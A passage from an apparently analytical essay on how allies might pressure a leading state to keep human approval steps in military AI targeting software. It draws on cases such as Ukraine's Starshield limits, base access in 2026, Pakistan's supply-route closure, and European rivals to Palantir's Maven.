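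Cook (2026), in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, reports Zelensky's complaint that interceptor drones lost their connection above 160 kilometres per hour and could not catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones. That limit was about half the previous speed of some drones. The attack drones were getting through to electrical substations at the time.

Whether Washington meant this as punishment is disputed. Ukraine also said it had gone several days in October without American warnings of incoming ballistic missiles, but the secretary of state denied any pause in intelligence sharing (Euronews, *Rubio denies there was any pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine*, 2026). When Ukraine complained about Starshield again in November, a SpaceX official told Altman that nothing had changed (*Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*, 2026). The timing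 makes Ukraine's account plausible but doesn't prove it.

Ukraine did not give in for long. It seems to have stopped attacking refineries for several days, although Moscow disputes this, and it resumed on 15 October. Ukraine had accepted a conditional ceasefire to get American intelligence back, but it would not sign away territory or give up one of its best ways of hurting the Russian economy. Even a very dependent state may refuse a demand if complying would weaken it enough militarily. A powerful state could refuse its allies' requests to constrain its AI for the same reason.

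The Ukrainian case also differs from the AI argument because Washington could easily check whether Ukraine had complied. Everyone could see whether Russian refineries were burning. An ally that demanded an approval step would find it harder to tell whether its partner was using it.

The speed limit suggests a way for allies to make refusals more credible. Ukraine's drones could still fly, but more slowly. An ally could likewise send its radar tracks late or leave out precise coordinates, which would probably provoke less anger than leaving a shared network. But if the ally denied doing so, its partner would not know what to change to restore full service.

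European governments would find it hard to do without American intelligence too. Two European officials told ABC News that Europe could not completely fill the gap in Ukraine if Washington cut back. There is no public sign that the United States has threatened such a cut to make an ally loosen a rule on AI. It may not need to, because a government that knows how much it could lose may keep its objections to itself.

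### How Lin-Greenberg's forecasts have held up

In a 2020 article, Lin-Greenberg examined how AI would strain alliances and expected trouble with burden-sharing, coordination in the field and joint decisions on using force. The article did not test whether allies restrain one another's AI. Later events support parts of its analysis.

Lin-Greenberg predicted a burden-sharing divide between allies that had military AI and those that did not. ICDS still describes adoption as uneven across NATO's European members. But NATO's purchase of Maven gave all 32 members access to advanced targeting software, so the more important divide in 2026 is over who controls that software. Lin-Greenberg expected Germany to be one of the "haves" because of its wealth and technology industry. Germany has strong AI companies, but its military is still choosing its own platform.

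Lin-Greenberg came closer to the present situation in predicting that states which mastered military AI early would gain more say over an alliance's standards, much as Estonia used its expertise in cyber warfare to shape NATO's doctrine. The United States now has that sort of influence through Maven, although, unlike a small country, it didn't need a specialty to be influential.

The warning about coordination has held up well. Lin-Greenberg expected states to withhold data in case a partner used it for another purpose, which is apparently why Britain and Canada restricted intelligence on drug boats in 2025. One remedy the article proposed was secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties run a calculation on their combined data without revealing their inputs to one another. A country could help to identify a missile launcher without revealing how good its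 cameras are. This protects secrets but wouldn't have helped with the boats, because Britain was worried about how the Americans would use the result.

The forecast about joint decisions has less support so far. Lin-Greenberg compared the effect of AI to a change in the 1970s, when NATO analysts cut their estimate of how long the Soviet bloc would need to prepare an invasion from 30 days to 14. Allied leaders then had four days to choose a response instead of a week. NATO reacted by giving its commanders more authority to order defensive measures, and it later considered letting them shoot down incoming missiles without consulting governments.

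Faster targeting did not rush allied governments in this way in 2026. Britain had time to refuse its bases, reconsider and publish terms, because it was deciding whether to support a campaign. Time pressure may be greater for individual strikes. If some bomber crews at Fairford received their targets only after take-off, British ministers had given permission before anyone knew what the aircraft would hit, much as NATO gave its commanders authority in advance.

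Public trust in AI has also been a poor predictor of which allies object. The article cited a 2018 survey in which 25 percent of Americans said they trusted AI, compared with 13 percent of Japanese, 21 percent of Canadians, 34 percent of Spaniards and 43 percent of Turks. Spain, where trust was higher than in the United States, refused the most help in 2026. No government has yet closed a base because its public dislikes autonomous weapons, although Lin-Greenberg thought Germany or South Korea might restrict their use.

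Some officials think AI will make coalitions easier to run. In ASPI's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight*, Marco Criscuolo of NATO's digital division suggests that AI could eventually translate between members' technical standards, of which NATO has about 2,000, so allies would have less need to agree on common ones. If he is right, interoperability will put less pressure on allies to adopt the same rules, whether strict or loose. However, converting one country's radar format into another's doesn't settle whether a person must approve a strike. Criscuolo also expects people to move from "full control" to managing semi-autonomous systems, a shift that an ally hoping for stricter human control would not welcome.

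### How a leading state can escape the pressure

The simplest way to escape this pressure is to act without the ally. In 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let an American infantry division cross the country to invade Iraq from the north, so the United States invaded from Kuwait and dropped paratroopers into the north. A state with a workaround loses no more from an ally's refusal than it loses by using the workaround. If the airbase in the numerical example is worth 30 but a longer flight path means a loss of only 4, even certain refusal would not outweigh a gain of 5.

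A leading state can also choose willing partners. More than three dozen countries joined the coalition that invaded Iraq in 2003, according to *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, so a reluctant government could not stop the war by staying out. This works especially well when partners offer the same thing. In March 2026, for example, American bombers that could not fly from Spain flew from England instead.

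A state has a harder time choosing partners by what their rules allow when each partner provides something different. For example, it may find five countries willing to host its aircraft but only one with a radar in the right place.

A less confrontational option is to keep the constraint for joint missions only. The software could require an officer's approval whenever it used an ally's data or an aircraft took off from an ally's base, and skip that step on national missions. If joint missions made up a fifth of the total and the gain from skipping approval were spread evenly across missions, the state would give up 1 of the 5 units of that gain and keep all its allies' help.

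Two arrangements are partial precedents for letting countries cooperate where they agree while leaving their other operations alone. NATO runs its own version of Maven under NATO's rules, while American forces use another version under American rules. The United States and Singapore agreed in 2019 to cooperate on AI for security but to focus on humanitarian assistance and disaster relief.

A constraint that applies only on joint missions might satisfy an ally that mainly wants to avoid complicity. It would do much less for an ally that hopes to restrain its partner everywhere, and that ally could learn little about the partner's other missions from what it saw on joint ones. Having separate modes for joint and other missions would also require crews to train for both, and they could select the wrong one. Some forces may therefore keep a single strict setting, as commanders in Afghanistan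 kept a single set of targeting rules.

Finally, a leading state can supply the system everyone uses. General Grynkewich, NATO's top commander, said he had "yet to find anything" that combined such varied data as flexibly as Maven, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. When an ally's headquarters relies on such a system, the ally has more to lose from a quarrel with the supplier and so moves towards the bottom row of the table.

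A supplier can impose strict limits as well as loose ones. An analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, cited by ABC News, noted in October that Ukraine had never had permission to use SpaceX's networks for strikes deep inside Russia. If Washington wanted every user of American targeting software to keep an approval step, it could probably enforce that more easily than any group of allies could. In 2026, however, its policy was to remove suppliers' limits on its own forces.

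### What strengthens the allies' position

#### Help with no good substitute

After NATO aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at a border post in November 2011, Pakistan closed its roads to NATO supplies for Afghanistan. The United States could send supplies through Central Asia instead, but the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, put the extra cost at $100 million a month. Pakistan reopened the roads in July 2012 after Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, said the United States was sorry for the losses. Pakistan's parliament had also demanded an end to American drone strikes in the country, but those continued. The seven-month closure therefore led to an apology but did not change how the United States chose and attacked its targets.

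Some sensors would be harder to replace than a road. Pine Gap, a ground station in central Australia run jointly with the United States, receives intelligence from American satellites watching much of Asia and the Middle East. Australia says that everything there happens with its "full knowledge and concurrence", and Australians work throughout the site. This gives Australia more insight than most hosts have. But in 2013 its defence minister explained that concurrence means approving the station's capabilities, not each activity. Even an ally in a strong position may prefer general approval to a say over individual targets.

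#### Several allies acting together

Suppose two allies each own a base, and the state needs only one of them but would lose 30 if both allies refused access. Each ally has a 30 percent chance of refusing if the state removes the approval step, and neither will refuse if the state keeps it. If the allies decide independently, the chance that both refuse is 9 percent, so the state expects to lose 2.7 and removes the step. If they agree to refuse or help together, that chance is 30 percent, so the state expects to lose 9 and keeps the step.

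The result is different if the operation needs both allies, for example one country's radar and another's runway. Even without an agreement, the chance that at least one refuses is 51 percent, so the expected loss is just over 15. A state at the centre of a kill chain that really depends on several countries could therefore face a good deal of pressure, which would give it a strong reason to build in backups.

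A single ally can break a joint refusal, as Portugal did in 1973. Spain and Britain did not act together in March 2026 either, because Britain accepted a limited legal case for helping. No group of allies has publicly agreed to withhold support from a partner whose AI lacks human control. NATO's custom of acting by consensus gave France a veto over targets in Kosovo, but it would not apply to an operation the United States ran outside NATO.

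#### Constraints in contracts

Governments that buy targeting software can ask for constraints as a condition of sale. A contract might require an approval step that only the buyer can turn off, notice before the supplier changes the underlying model, and access to logs and test results. Public bodies in the European Union already have template clauses on human oversight and record-keeping for buying high-risk civilian AI. The EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems, so adopting such terms would be voluntary for a defence ministry.

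The Pentagon is the best evidence that a large buyer can dictate terms, but it used that power to remove limits. It demanded "any lawful use" from its AI suppliers, and the administration cancelled Anthropic's contracts when the company refused. No allied defence ministry is publicly known to have used a contract to secure human control over targeting software. European buyers would also struggle to threaten Palantir with losing a sale while NATO's commander says he can't find anything as good.

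A strict contract would govern only the buyer's version, but it might also influence the American one. Once a company has built a good approval screen and logging system for Germany, it can offer them to the Pentagon cheaply. That would make a constraint less of a burden for a state undecided about keeping it, but not for one that considered the approval step itself too slow.

#### European alternatives

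In July 2026 the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) set out plans to "significantly reduce dependencies on non-European tech suppliers". France and Germany also agreed to explore a military data network based partly on Arcadia, a French rival to Maven. Both countries' spy agencies had already replaced Palantir with the French company ChapsVision, according to *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* (Stanciuc, 2026).

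The Jerusalem Post reported in November that France hopes to have Arcadia ready for field use by mid-2027, and that the Netherlands wants to replace its Palantir software within two years. A person familiar with Germany's search said its shortlist excludes Palantir, and the systems on it should meet about 80 percent of Germany's needs within a year. Germany therefore seems prepared to give up some capability for more control over its data.

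It is less certain whether Europe can agree on one system. Leaked German notes describe a worry that Arcadia would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on French ones, according to TNW's *Berlin fears France's Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*. The European Commission refused to treat Arcadia as a common European project, and Germany is building its own platform. Several national systems would protect each government from depending on a single supplier but recreate the interoperability problem within Europe.

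These governments mainly want independence from the United States, and they won't necessarily build stricter software. France's armed forces minister promoted Arcadia to the French Senate as sovereign, interoperable and compatible with NATO standards. Software can fit that description without requiring a minimum amount of human control, since NATO has not set one.

Alternatives would still make a European refusal more credible. In the earlier example, an ally whose loss from refusing fell from 10 to 4 would go from helping in every case to helping only when the AI was constrained. But its help could also become less valuable, because if European data no longer flows into American software, the United States loses less when Europe withholds it. Access to bases would not lose value in this way, because Germany would still control the land under Ramstein even if it ran its headquarters on German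 software.
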